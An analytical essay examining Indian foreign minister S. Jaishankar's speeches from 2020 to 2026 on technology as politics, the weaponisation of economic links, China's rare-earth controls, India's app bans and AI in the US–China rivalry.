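# S. Jaishankar on AI, technology and the weaponisation of economic links

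## Jaishankar's office and his claim that technology is political

Subrahmanyam Jaishankar has been India's External Affairs Minister (EAM), the country's foreign minister, since 30 May 2019. In speeches since 2020 he has argued that states now use technology, data, trade and finance to put pressure on one another, and that artificial intelligence will change which states hold power. He was a diplomat for most of his working life, having joined the Indian Foreign Service in 1977. According to the host's introduction in *EAM's remarks at the Global Technology Summit* (2020), he played a key role in negotiating the civil nuclear agreement between India and the United States. That agreement opened civil nuclear trade to India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

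His official biography, the Ministry of External Affairs' *External Affairs Minister*, records that he was ambassador to China from 2009 to 2013 and to the United States from 2013 to 2015. He then served as Foreign Secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, until 2018. He has therefore worked in both Beijing and Washington, whose rivalry over AI he now comments on. One of his main negotiations was about who may sell a sensitive technology to whom.

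### What a foreign minister decides about AI

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), rather than Jaishankar's foreign ministry, is responsible for India's domestic AI policy. In April 2026 MeitY announced an AI Governance and Economic Group, which the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called it India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across government. MeitY's order gives seats to the government's scientific and economic advisers, to senior officials from telecommunications, economic affairs and science, and to the National Security Council Secretariat, but none to the foreign ministry.

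Jaishankar's ministry set up a division for New, Emerging and Strategic Technologies (NEST) in January 2020. The division prepares India's positions for international negotiations on technology rules and standards, and it assesses what new technologies mean for foreign policy. Its terms of reference, set out in the Ministry of External Affairs' *New, Emerging & Strategic Technology (NEST) Division*, bar it from taking over the international work of other ministries. For example, NEST helped India join the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental forum, as a founding member in June 2020, but MeitY represents India in its proceedings.

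Jaishankar also states India's position abroad. Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that countries should be free to develop AI that serves their own priorities. His speeches are therefore decent evidence of how India intends to bargain with other states, but much weaker evidence of its future AI laws or spending.

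Much of the record comes from two conferences. The Raisina Dialogue is India's annual foreign-policy conference in New Delhi, which the ministry hosts with the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank. The Global Technology Summit covers technology and geopolitics. The ministry has co-hosted it since 2016 with Carnegie India, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to the High Commission of India, Canberra's *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022). At both, Jaishankar speaks as a host to people who have mostly come because they already think technology matters to geopolitics, so he has little reason to argue otherwise.

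### Terms

Some of the terms in this debate are Jaishankar's own, and others come from people who write about him. In October 2026, he described a world of "choke points" where countries use their leverage with far less restraint, as reported in IANS's *Navigating through turbulent era, need good judgment and steady hand* (2026). In November, he predicted a multipolar order and said India would have to diversify and "de-risk", according to Hindustan Times' *Emerging world order will be multipolar, transactional, unstable* (2026). At the 2020 summit, he described Atmanirbhar Bharat as an approach to building "greater economic strengths at home". The definitions below are working definitions.

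| Term | Meaning | Whose term |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Using a trade, finance, technology or transport link that another country depends on to put pressure on it | Jaishankar's |
| Chokepoint | A point in a network or supply chain that few control and many need, so that whoever controls it can cut others off | Jaishankar's |
| De-risking | Reducing dependence on a supplier or market that could cut a country off or use the dependence as leverage, without ending trade with it | Jaishankar's |
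| Multipolarity | A distribution of power in which several states matter and none dominates | Jaishankar's |
| Strategic autonomy | India's policy of keeping its freedom to choose partners issue by issue, without a binding alliance | Indian foreign policy |
| Atmanirbhar Bharat | "Self-reliant India", the Modi government's programme to build industrial and technological capacity at home | Indian government |
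| Export controls | Government limits on selling listed goods or technology, such as advanced AI chips, to particular countries or buyers | General |
| Open-weight model | An AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run | General |
| Techno-nationalism | Policy that treats a country's technological strength as a matter of national security and rivalry | Analysts' |
| Swing technology partner | A country whose choice of technology partners could tip the balance between rival powers | Analysts' |

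### The 2020 address: security inside the border

On 14 December 2020 Jaishankar opened the Global Technology Summit with a short address, then joined a discussion with William J. Burns, a former US Deputy Secretary of State who headed the Carnegie Endowment at the time. The organisers had framed the event around how political technology had become, and Jaishankar said he could not think of a better framing.

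He began by describing a world that had become more multipolar and less multilateral, in which more states mattered and common institutions worked less well. Globalisation had produced winners and losers within societies and unequal gains between nations, and he saw much of current politics as a reaction to that. He treated technology as one element of globalisation. It had connected the world but also made it "much more interpenetrate", in the transcript's rough rendering.

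Most of the argument depends on that clumsy phrase. Interdependence, the more familiar idea, means that each country needs what the other sells. Interpenetration seems to mean a closer connection, in which one country's equipment, software and services run inside the other's homes and offices. A government worried about interdependence can watch what crosses its frontier, but one worried about interpenetration has to think about things that crossed long ago and are now part of daily life. Jaishankar said that national security used to concern what lay outside, and that the distinction between domestic and external "has effectively vanished".

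In the discussion with Burns, he described two consequences. The first is that security now covers more areas. Covid had added health, data was also included, and on a visit to the Gulf two weeks earlier he had noticed a concern about food supplies that he had not encountered on previous visits. The second is that very few countries can respond freely to these threats, because they depend on one another. He compared the change to the way armies moved from land to sea, then to air and space. Those are physical domains, but he thought pretty much every human activity had now become political, with finance, trade and connectivity serving as pressure points.

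"Vanished" is probably too strong. India had banned a number of foreign apps that same year, and a state that can order foreign software off the phones in its territory still has a border of a kind. Jaishankar could answer that the ban supports him, because the government had to regulate what its own citizens did at home to deal with an outside threat. The border would then survive as a legal line but matter less as a defence, which is a more modest claim and easier to believe.

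He offered his ministry's new division, NEST, as a sign that the government had accepted the point. He had defended the division at the Raisina Dialogue that January, arguing that treating technology as economics was a habit of twenty or thirty years earlier, as reported in Business Insider India's *India's foreign minister explains why the MEA needs a separate division* (2020). Two items in NEST's terms of reference fit the interpenetration argument closely. The division is to assess what the sources of a technology imply for national security in India, and to identify the strategies behind the technologies that partner countries deploy there. The second item covers partners as well as rivals. The Ministry of External Affairs describes more routine work by NEST between 2020 and 2025, mostly inputs to negotiations, memoranda of understanding, events and a monthly newsletter. It mentions no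 assessment of a particular supplier, though it would be unlikely to publish one.

### The 2022 address: "neutral" technology and the questions about data

Jaishankar made the claim most sharply on 29 November 2022, in his inaugural address to the seventh summit. The programme in Carnegie India's *2022 Global Technology Summit* (2022) lists the theme as "Geopolitics of Technology". His 2020 remarks have an official transcript, but the quotations from this address come from news reports, which do not always agree. Firstpost's *Global technology summit 2022* (2022), a report by the news agency ANI, quotes him telling the audience to "stop pretending" that there was something neutral about technology. The syndicated report on NDTV has "stop thinking".

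In ANI's account, Jaishankar went on to say, "Technology is no more neutral than economics or any other activity." This makes his claim that technology is political less dramatic than it first sounds, since it treats technology like everything else people do. But he also said that technology had a very strong political connotation built into it, which sounds like a claim about the machines themselves.

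He was more careful at Raisina in 2020, where he said that some technologies are strategic by nature, while others become strategic because of who uses them, how and with what intent. This view seems better because the same network equipment might worry one buyer and not another, which would be inexplicable if its politics were wholly built in.

It is also unclear how new he thinks this is. In 2022 he granted that one could argue technology had always been at the heart of geopolitics, and mentioned nuclear technology, space and the internet. If so, the change is in how far technology reaches and who controls it. He came close to saying this at the tenth summit on 3 December 2026. Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026) reports that he contrasted the closely guarded nuclear and space programmes of the past with today's technologies, which are commercial and part of everyday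 life.

The most concrete part of the 2022 address concerned data. Jaishankar said Indians had woken up in the previous two years to the questions of where their data resides, who processes and harvests it, and what they do with it. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Data may sit on a server in India while a foreign company processes it, and that company may have to obey a foreign government. A processor with full access may also do nothing objectionable with the data. Without naming China, Jaishankar used the same concern to explain the app bans of 2020, according to ThePrint (2022). He said the government had worried about where Indian data was going, and that this had become a matter of national security rather than business.

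He then moved from data to the states behind the companies. The Westphalian model, named after the peace settlement of 1648, treats states as sovereign equals whose internal affairs are their own business. ANI reported Jaishankar as saying that this model "is over". He said that states are not black boxes, and that in an age of technological interpenetration "it does matter what happens inside the black box". The six-point summary that South Asia Times (2022) credited to Carnegie India and Jaishankar is milder, describing the model as "not the final word".

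The milder wording fits better with what he said at the UN in 2026, when he defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" for AI. It would be odd for him to defend that right if he had already declared sovereign equality finished. The two positions are compatible if he means that India may judge a supplier's home country before trusting the supplier, without claiming any say over how that country runs itself.

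He also said that "the rise of India is deeply linked to the rise of Indian technology," according to NDTV, and gave semiconductors, 5G, artificial intelligence, commercial space launches and satellite fabrication as examples. His claim is about India making technology. A country could also grow richer by using other countries' technology well, but the questions about data would then become more pressing. He expects big players to try to become more capable technologically, and thinks this will be key to "global rebalancing", the shift of power among the major states. He did not say how much of India's rise depends on its technology. In 2020 he had said that his benchmark for foreign policy was ultimately the employment it produced.

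### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Jaishankar has not set the argument out formally. Put together from the two addresses, it runs roughly like this:

1. Foreign technology now operates inside a country's homes, businesses and government, and no longer only at its edges.
2. Whoever supplies or runs that technology may gain access to data, or some other hold over the people who rely on it.
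3. How a supplier will use that position depends partly on the state and society it comes from.
4. National security includes harm that arrives by this route.
5. So choosing a technology is a question of security and foreign policy as well as of price and quality.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The fourth is largely a matter of definition, but if health, food, energy and data all count as security, the label is little help in deciding which to protect first. The second premise needs checking case by case, because leverage that is serious in a telecoms network may be trivial in a photo filter.

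The third premise is the most open to criticism. Jaishankar defended it in 2020 by saying that trust is shaped by behaviour and, to some degree, by "sociology", because a state that behaves one way at home will largely behave the same way abroad. He offered no evidence for this generalisation. Democracies spy on foreigners too, and a company may care more about its customers than about its government. He did add that a country's record counts, and that a "scarring experience or two" can erode trust. His own example also suggests that record matters. He told Burns that India and the United States used to ask too many questions about each other, and that they would not ask those questions now. Both countries had been democracies throughout, so domestic character alone can't explain the change.

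### A weak reading and a strong one

The conclusion can be read in two quite different ways. The weak reading is that technology has political effects and governments should take them into account, which few people would contest in 2026. The strong reading is that choosing a supplier means choosing a side, so ordering network equipment would be something like joining an alliance.

Most of his official words support only the weak reading, including "Technology is clearly very political" from the 2020 transcript. In a speech in Hyderabad a month earlier, *Keynote Address By External Affairs Minister Dr. S. Jaishankar*, Jaishankar (2020) said that as technology and production become more integrated, choices have "a much deeper strategic implication". This sounds stronger, but the passage is about whether trade agreements would lock India into commitments that hurt its industry, not about picking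 a supplier.

Press reports from 2022 provide the best support for the strong reading. Jaishankar predicted more talk of "trusted geographies", meaning places a country trusts to handle data, and said the phrase's geopolitical connotation was very clear. He also said that geopolitics "does come down to partners, choices". NDTV reported him as saying that technology would play a key role in striking alliances. From these remarks alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that he thinks supply and alignment go together.

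But ThePrint reported that his tests for a key partner were who gives India access, who collaborates with it and who provides a market. A country could pass all three without being on India's side in any wider quarrel. India's conduct while he was setting up NEST also fits the strong reading badly. The ministry announced the division only days after the government had let all network equipment makers, China's Huawei among them, take part in 5G trials, a sequence noted in IndBiz's *MEA sets up NEST unit to focus on tech diplomacy* (2020). Trials are not contracts, and the app bans later that year could show that the government changed its mind. But in those bans India refused particular products over data, which falls well short of joining a bloc.

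Strategic autonomy is another reason to doubt that he holds the strong reading in general. The policy requires India to be able to buy from one power and work with another, which would be close to impossible if every choice of supplier were a choice of alignment. He appears to believe that a supplier gives its home state a possible hold over the buyer, and that the buyer should ask how likely that state is to use it. For a harmless product from a friendly country, that use may be very unlikely, and then the weak reading is enough. The strong reading starts to look right when the product is hard to replace and the state behind it has shown that it will use such a hold.

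## What he means by weaponisation

Jaishankar calls the use of such a hold weaponisation. He was already using the word in December 2020, though with some care. He told Burns that almost every human activity had become political, and added that "some countries even weaponized" it. The second claim is much narrower than the first, since it covers only governments that went on to turn such activity against others.

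In his view, countries could use connectivity, such as ports, railways and cables, to attract others as well as to pressure them. The two are related, because a country that accepts a cheap port may come to depend on the country that provided it, which could use that dependence later. He added that technology had "raised it to the power". He presumably meant that technology multiplies the other forms of pressure, because payments and ports now run on software, but he did not explain.

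By 2022 he had dropped the qualifier "some countries". In a lecture at the Indian Institute of Management Calcutta on 2 November, he traced a larger change in world affairs to "the weaponisation of everything", according to The Times of India's *Weaponisation of everything* (2022). He said that trade, connectivity, debt, resources and even tourism had already become points of political pressure, and that the war in Ukraine had dramatically widened the practice. He called the scale of the technology controls, service restrictions and asset seizures "truly breathtaking".

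He named no country, but those are mostly measures that Western governments took against Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Russia also weaponised economic links. *Navigating a world of all-round weaponisation*, Chaulia's commentary on similar remarks by Jaishankar, lists Russia's blockade of Ukrainian grain and its halting of gas supplies to Europe alongside the Western cap on the price of Russian oil. India was buying that oil and had not joined the sanctions, so Jaishankar had good reason to describe weaponisation as something that states do in general.

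In a calmer passage of the Calcutta lecture, Jaishankar called the globalised era a "double-edged world" and said that the supply chains which caused disruption when they failed had been a boon when they worked. He was not recommending that India cut its links.

### Less restraint: the speeches of 2025 and 2026

On 19 March 2025 Jaishankar sat on a Raisina Dialogue panel with executives from Meta, the shipbuilder Fincantieri and SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments. The moderator asked whether tariffs and technology restrictions should have a place in India's foreign policy, given that India had historically shied away from them. According to The Singju Post's transcript, *Commisars and Capitalists*, he replied that tariffs, sanctions and export controls were a reality, and that the past decade had seen much greater weaponisation of almost any capability or economic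 activity. He did not quite answer the question, but he accepted the blurring of business and security as part of "the playing conditions" and said he would "ideally even leverage it where I can".

He offered two ways to respond. One is to be on the right side of the weapon while others get hit, which gave Firstpost its headline, *Stay on the right side of weaponisation so you don’t get hit* (2025). The other is to do business with partners whose interests do not clash with India's. He named the European Union, Britain and the United States, with which India was then negotiating trade deals. He thought building an alternative system would be "an aberration" because it was smarter to make the existing one work.

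Both responses soon looked less reliable, because a country can choose its partners carefully and still have economic links used against it. Outlook Business' *Trade Calculations Being Overturned by Tariff Volatility* reports that by October the United States had doubled its tariffs on Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of that as a penalty for buying Russian crude.

At the same panel he applied the idea to data and AI. He said that where a product came from did not matter beyond a point in the manufacturing era, but that it does in the digital era. He added "who develops the AI based on our data" to the questions he had asked about data in 2022. His reasoning seems to be that a maker has no further contact with a refrigerator once it is sold, while a digital service keeps sending information back. Outlook Business' *Jaishankar flags Concern over Weaponisation of Trade* presented this as a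 call for norms and regulations on big data and AI, but in the remarks it quotes he talks about whom India can trust and proposes no rule.

Jaishankar gave his fullest explanation of why restraint has weakened in two speeches in New Delhi that October. In *EAM’s address at the Aravalli Summit 2025* (Jaishankar, 2025), given at Jawaharlal Nehru University's School of International Studies on 6 October, he said that "tariff volatility" was overturning trade calculations and that belief in a balance of power was giving way to "actions based on margins of power". He had explained the second phrase a day earlier, in *EAM’s address at the 04th Kautilya Economic Conclave in New Delhi* (Jaishankar, 2025), saying that major powers seem to think they need the rest of the world less than before, so they are prepared to use a margin of advantage where they have one.

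Under a balance of power, a strong state holds back partly because it will need other states later, or because they may combine against it. If it comes to believe it can manage without them, it has less reason to hold back, even if its strength hasn't changed.

In *Keynote address by EAM Dr. S Jaishankar at the Jeju Forum*, delivered in South Korea on 25 June 2026, Jaishankar (2026) said the world's predicament was "not just structural; it is also strongly behavioural". The structural part is the financial strength, production capacity, market share and control over resources that states now use as leverage. States are also behaving differently, taking more risks and deploying these capabilities "with less hesitation". He also said that fragmentation was not altogether bad, since it means less dominance, and that diversifying supply would limit economic "hostage taking".

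By November 2026 Jaishankar was treating the weaponisation of economic links as permanent. In Tokyo he listed "weaponisation and choke points as enduring realities", IANS reported in *India and Japan must secure own national interests, promote growth and stability* (2026).

India's position on weaponisation is a little awkward. In May 2026 Jaishankar listed opposition to the weaponisation of market shares and resources among India's principles, according to *India Opposes Weaponisation of Market Shares and Resources* (2026). In October he said that every country needs cards to play. IANS reported him as saying that a capability such as chipmaking stops others from coercing India and can also be "deployed internationally to give you a stronger card". The two positions are compatible if India holds its cards only to deter others, but "deployed" suggests a more active use.

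### The argument and its weakest step

Together, the speeches form a three-step argument. Trade, finance and technology link countries unequally, so one side can often bear losing a link better than the other. Governments on the stronger side are now more willing to threaten to cut it. So his earlier conclusion that choosing a technology supplier is partly a security decision also applies to markets and payment systems.

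The middle step has the weakest support. Jaishankar gives no count of coercive measures, and the practice is old. Arab oil producers embargoed the United States in 1973. In the Aravalli speech, he recalled working early in his career on fuel supply for Tarapur, an Indian nuclear power station. The United States had stopped supplying its fuel in the years after India's 1974 nuclear test. If the claim is that states have only recently discovered this kind of pressure, his own experience is evidence against it.

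But he usually compares the present with a decade ago, and over that period he is probably right. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, and in 2025 the United States put a 50 per cent tariff on a country it wanted as a strategic partner. Either step would have seemed very unlikely in 2015.

The last step does not follow for every link. Guarding against a cut-off costs money, which is worth spending only if the cut-off is reasonably likely and would do real damage. Jaishankar's preference for making existing systems work suggests that he accepts this.

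### Farrell and Newman's narrower idea

Political scientists have a related term with a narrower meaning. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from the finding that large networks tend to develop hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

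To weaponise a network, a state needs both a hub on its territory and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman test this on two networks. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies can both demand information and shut others out if they agree to do so. On the internet, the United States can obtain information from the companies at the centre without its allies' consent, but it lacks the institutions to make those companies cut other countries off.

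Jaishankar does not cite Farrell and Newman in the official texts of the Aravalli, Kautilya or Jeju speeches, and he may well have reached a similar view from watching the same events. His worry about who processes Indian data resembles their panopticon effect, and his choke points resemble theirs. But he includes much that they leave out. A tariff doesn't need a hub, only a large market that others want to sell to, and Farrell and Newman treat denying access to a state's own market as the older and better-studied kind of pressure. Tourism, which he listed in Calcutta, works in much the same way.

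This leads to the complaint that applying the term to "everything" makes it too broad to be useful. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the narrower concept as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition excludes some cases, but a government cannot decide what to prepare for from a word that covers a travel warning, a tariff and the seizure of a central bank's reserves.

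The best reply comes from Jaishankar's remarks of October 2026: "You get into that weaponisation mentality, then everything starts to be weaponised." Here "everything" describes a habit: a government that has successfully used one economic link as a weapon looks for another, so a link that is harmless today may not stay so. I think this makes the phrase defensible as a description of behaviour. Farrell and Newman's questions are more helpful for deciding which dependence to reduce first. They ask who controls the hub, whether their government can command them, and whether there is a way round it.

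### China's rare-earth controls

Sixteen days after Jaishankar told the Raisina audience that the origin of manufactured goods had once hardly mattered, China's handling of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, showed how much it can matter. Small amounts of a few rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot, making them valuable in electric motors. China produces about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets.

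On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The rule applied to buyers everywhere. India had imported about 540 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in the previous financial year, more than 80 per cent of them from China, according to the rating agency Crisil.

An Indian company now had to declare what the magnets were for, obtain its own government's endorsement and wait for China's approval. Crisil reported that by the end of May the Indian government had endorsed nearly 30 applications and China had approved none. Manufacturers held only a few weeks' stock. In June Reuters reported that Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, had cut its April-to-September production plan for its first electric car from about 26,500 vehicles to about 8,200. The company still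 hoped to reach its full-year target by building more cars later.

The case strongly supports Jaishankar's first step. The magnets are a small part of a car's cost, but a carmaker cannot finish the car without them, so a small trade gave China considerable leverage. The case also shows both of Farrell and Newman's effects at once, since Beijing can use the licence forms to withhold magnets and to learn which foreign firms use them and for what.

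China's export controls on rare earths fit less well with the idea of a weapon aimed at someone. China described them as a security measure covering goods with military uses, and their timing suggests that the intended target was the United States. India was probably a bystander. Jaishankar's two responses assume that a country can avoid harm by choosing its friends well, but that offers little protection when the supplier restricts everyone. In the Aravalli speech he gave the subject one line, calling competition for rare earths and critical minerals "visceral". Three days later China widened the controls, though it suspended the expansion in November after a truce with Washington.

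### Are India's app bans a weapon too?

India has itself shut out a rival's technology. On 29 June 2020, two weeks after a border clash in the Galwan valley killed 20 Indian soldiers, the government blocked 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, which had about 200 million users in India. Later orders raised the total to more than 200 by the end of the year.

Jaishankar gave concern about data as the reason for the ban, which would make it defensive. But the timing makes it look like retaliation. The data risk had existed before the clash, and Ravi Shankar Prasad, then the IT minister, called the ban a "digital strike".

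A ban meant to protect data works as soon as the data stops flowing, even if Beijing never notices, while a ban meant as pressure works only if Beijing minds enough to change course. India did not lift the bans in exchange for concessions when relations with China began to improve in late 2024, and in August 2025 it denied reports that it had unblocked TikTok. This suggests that the data concern was real, even if the clash prompted the government to act.

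The bans also gave India little leverage. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, lost a great many users, but China lost nothing essential. So the bans seem to be mainly defensive, with an element of punishment. India should be a little careful about making that argument, though, because China also cites security for its magnet licences. The effects of the two policies distinguish them better than the stated reasons do. India refused a product that its makers could sell elsewhere, while China held back a component that Indian factories could not quickly replace.

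### Do such weapons wear out?

A state that uses a chokepoint gives its customers a reason to look for alternatives. When the United States stopped fuelling Tarapur, France took over the supply. In November 2025 India's cabinet approved 72.8 billion rupees, about $800 million, to build capacity for 6,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets a year, roughly eleven times what the country had been importing. Farrell and Newman also raise the "potential overuse" of these tools and how targeted states respond. At the Raisina panel, Marianne Demarchi of SWIFT said that financial systems were already starting to disconnect from one another.

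But a magnet plant takes years to build and still needs refined metals, while a carmaker runs out of stock in weeks. The supplier can also resume sales at a low price just as the new plant opens, leaving the plant without customers. A threatened country may therefore become less dependent over the next decade, but it has little protection this year. The objection does weaken the claim that any particular choke point is an "enduring" reality, though Jaishankar could reply that new ones will appear as old ones fade.

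Mutual dependence is the other possible restraint. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman dispute, argue that networks have several hubs and that each side is usually vulnerable to the other. Nye adds that entangled states are less likely to launch attacks that would also hurt themselves. Jaishankar partly agrees. In the Aravalli speech he called interdependence "both a stabilizer and at the same time a vulnerability".

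The truce of late 2025 is some evidence that mutual dependence encourages restraint, since China and the United States each had something the other badly needed. But they reached it only after both had used their economic weapons, and India had no comparable leverage. India bought about $113 billion of goods from China in the 2024–25 financial year and sold it about $14 billion. Those totals can mislead, because a country with a large surplus also has a large market to lose. A country's restraint depends more on what it would lose from each particular cut-off. Withholding a few hundred tonnes of magnets costs China very little in lost sales, so India would have to threaten something much larger to make it reconsider.

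## AI, the US–China rivalry and the balance of power

India has little to threaten China with, so it has good reason to care how China gets on with the United States. Jaishankar addressed this subject on 11 April 2025, when he opened the ninth Global Technology Summit. He joked that, besides technology, everyone had gathered to discuss "the other 'T' word", tariffs, and asked the audience to think about how the two were connected. He then discussed the United States, China and Europe in turn.

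Jaishankar said Washington's new approach to the world would have "particularly profound" consequences for technology, according to The Tribune's *"US has fundamentally changed its approach to engaging the world," EAM Jaishankar* (2025). This was partly because the United States drives so much of the world's technology. He also thought technology had a big role in "making America great again", a connection that had been less clear in Donald Trump's first term. If he is right, Washington will probably be choosier about which foreign buyers get American technology and on what terms.

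He called China's advance an "evolution", which unfolded gradually more than through dramatic events. According to the organisers' summary in Carnegie India's *Report 2025* (2025), he considered it as significant as the American shift. StratNews Global's *Two Ts, One Planet* (2025) links his point to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose capable, low-cost AI model startled American investors in January 2025. That account should be read with some care because it has him citing a speech by Vice President Harris at the Paris AI summit. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press that JD Vance gave the speech, in which he warned against "excessive regulation" of AI. The account's quotations about the United States match the agency reports in The Tribune, but some of its livelier ones, including a joke about source code and surveillance, do not appear there.

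When asked whether India might ban DeepSeek as it had banned TikTok, Jaishankar said he would be "deeply evasive" and that he did not think there was any determination yet, according to Lokmat Times' *I don't think there is any determination* (2025). Two months earlier, Vaishnaw, the IT minister, had said the government would host an open-source model like DeepSeek's on Indian servers. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so India can run one without sending any data to China, which was not an option with TikTok. A locally hosted model could still reflect its makers' bias on, say, the disputed border.

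Jaishankar cited Europe as a warning. Five years earlier, he said, it had worked out "the ideal triangulation between the United States, Russia, and China", but now every side of the triangle was under stress. He was presumably referring to Europe's reliance on American protection, Russian gas and Chinese customers. India has a similar triangle, since it works with American technology firms, buys Russian oil and arms, and imports heavily from China. Jaishankar drew a more reassuring lesson for India, that Europe's troubles had made it a more serious partner.

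### The Goldilocks problem

At the same summit he said that India had "actually seen both extremes" of US–China relations. In the first decades after India's independence, the two powers were sharply at odds and India was caught in the middle. The next period was "even worse", he said, because the two worked closely together and India was "at the wrong end of it". He called this a Goldilocks problem, after the fairy-tale girl who wants her porridge neither too hot nor too cold, and added that the two powers were "not going to oblige the rest of the world". The Tribune's agency report, *"Goldilocks problem," EAM on US-China collaboration*, prints these two remarks several paragraphs apart, but they seem to belong together.

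India's history gives his ranking some support, because at least one of the two powers found India useful while they were at odds. When China defeated India in a border war in 1962, the United States sent India arms, partly because it was then hostile to China. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing to begin a reconciliation, and when India and Pakistan went to war that December, the United States and China both sided with Pakistan. In 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin issued a joint statement on how South Asian countries should behave, which India rejected.

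He did not work through what India would gain and lose in each case, but it is worth trying.

If the United States and China were in open conflict, India would attract more interest from the United States, as a counterweight to China, and from companies moving their factories out of China. But both powers would press India to choose a side, which its policy of strategic autonomy is meant to avoid, and their export controls would affect countries outside the conflict, as China's licensing of magnet exports did. A war over Taiwan would be much worse, because factories there make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

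India wants a managed rivalry between the US and China. In July 2025 Jaishankar said that the US–China relationship had acquired "a much sharper competitive edge" and that India would look for ways to further its interests amid that competition, as reported in Lokmat Times' *Create an equilibrium that is fair to us* (2025). He wanted to get the most out of India's "convergences" with Washington while steadying relations with Beijing. But even a managed rivalry can hurt India. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion rule, which aimed largely to stop advanced chips reaching China through third countries. The rule put India in a middle tier of countries and capped its chip imports. Participants at the April summit complained that it constrained AI infrastructure in India, according to Carnegie India. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before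 most of it took effect, so the main harm to India was a few months of uncertainty.

A US–China bargain would bring India calmer supply chains and a lower risk of war. It would also make India less useful to both sides, and they might settle matters that affect it without consulting it. The truce of autumn 2025 was a small example. Trump called his meeting with Xi Jinping the "G2", and afterwards said that the American tariff on Chinese goods would fall to 47 per cent. The headline rate on Indian goods was then 50 per cent, even though Washington wanted India as a partner against China.

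Whether a US–China bargain is worse for India than conflict depends on what India is trying to protect. Jaishankar's ranking looks right for India's negotiating leverage, but a bargain is clearly better for its supplies of magnets and chips. The phrase "even worse" makes sense only if the contest it refers to stops well short of war.

### No "big deal between powers"

Eleven months later he sounded much less worried about a bargain. At the Raisina Dialogue on 6 March 2026, he said that some of the bigger countries would make "temporary compacts on limited issues". But there would not be "some big deal between powers" that the rest of the world has to put up with, because "that era is over", according to The Statesman's *'Multipolarity is here to stay'* (2026). He reasoned that no country now has "hegemony over so many domains that it is an overall hegemon", according to Lokmat Times' *No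 country today is an overall hegemon* (2026). Different parts of the world would lead in different domains, he said, so power had "spread out much more".

Jaishankar seems to have grown more confident between the two remarks, but he probably hasn't changed his mind much. The Goldilocks remark was about what would be bad for India, and the Raisina remark was about what is likely to happen. He could dread an outcome and still think it improbable. He had also made the more hopeful argument before the Goldilocks remark. In March 2025, at the London think tank Chatham House, he said that the Trump administration was moving towards multipolarity and that this suited India, according to Outlook Business' *Donald Trump's Move Towards Multipolarity Suits India*.

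The added confidence isn't fully justified, because the lack of a single hegemon does not rule out two countries dominating together. If the United States leads in chips and China in rare earths, the two could agree on terms that other countries have to accept. Even a small deal could hurt those countries. The 2025 truce was a temporary agreement on limited issues, the kind Jaishankar expects more of.

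By October 2026 he was saying that the United States had "deliberately become a lonelier power", as Hindustan Times reported in *'US has deliberately become a lonelier power'* (2026). A country with fewer friends will find it harder to impose a settlement, but it also has fewer friends to consult before making one with China. The following month, Hindustan Times reported, he predicted an order that would be transactional and unstable as well as multipolar, which is rather closer to the Goldilocks remark.

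### AI as an instrument of national power

In these speeches, Jaishankar usually mentions AI as one item in a list of technologies. He gave it a speech of its own on 7 October 2025 at the Trust and Safety India Festival, a preparatory event for the AI summit that India hosted the following February (Embassy of India, Kathmandu, *EAM's remarks at Trust & Safety India Festival 2025*, 2025). He argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because its effects would be "all-pervasive and not just sectoral", and that it would therefore produce "new players and new power centres". He did not say whether these would be states or companies.

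Jaishankar expected common rules for AI to be hard to reach. He said that every game-changing technology had prompted attempts at a global discussion, and that each time countries were tempted to put "narrow self-interest above collective good". He also said that people with "skin in the game" were shaping some of the talk about AI's benefits and risks.

The following February, in Pune, he put the self-interest more plainly, saying that AI, semiconductors, data and critical minerals were no longer only drivers of growth but "also instruments of national power", according to the official text, Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *EAM's remarks during Asia Economic Dialogue (February 26, 2026)* (2026). These instruments work differently, because a government can stop a shipment of chips or minerals at the port but cannot take back a dataset or a trained model once someone abroad has a copy.

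In the same speech he said that India should be "steadily expanding its comprehensive national power". This is hard to reconcile with the October appeal to the collective good. Each state would be safer if all accepted limits on AI, but each would also gain by accepting fewer limits than its rivals. Jaishankar describes both sides of this problem well but has not said what India would give up to help solve it.

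He gave his most specific warning about AI and conflict at the United Nations in September 2026, where he co-chaired a meeting on maritime security with the Greek foreign minister, George Gerapetritis. He said AI could help find people lost at sea and protect ports, but could also help attackers map the weaknesses of ships, networks and undersea infrastructure. More autonomous systems at sea raised questions of "attribution, accountability & escalation, while also compressing decision making time", according to Open Magazine's *AI Can Protect Ships—and Target Them* (2026).

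Those problems make each other worse. If a tanker's navigation fails near a disputed strait, the cause might be a fault, a criminal or a hostile navy, and finding out takes days. But if automated systems on both sides are already reacting, commanders may have only minutes to decide, and one of them could retaliate against a state that did nothing. Jaishankar's remedies were the UN Charter, the law of the sea, more transparency and measures to build confidence. These would help after an incident, when states argue over who was responsible, but would do less in the first few minutes unless navies had already agreed how to contact each other and what their automated systems may do unsupervised.

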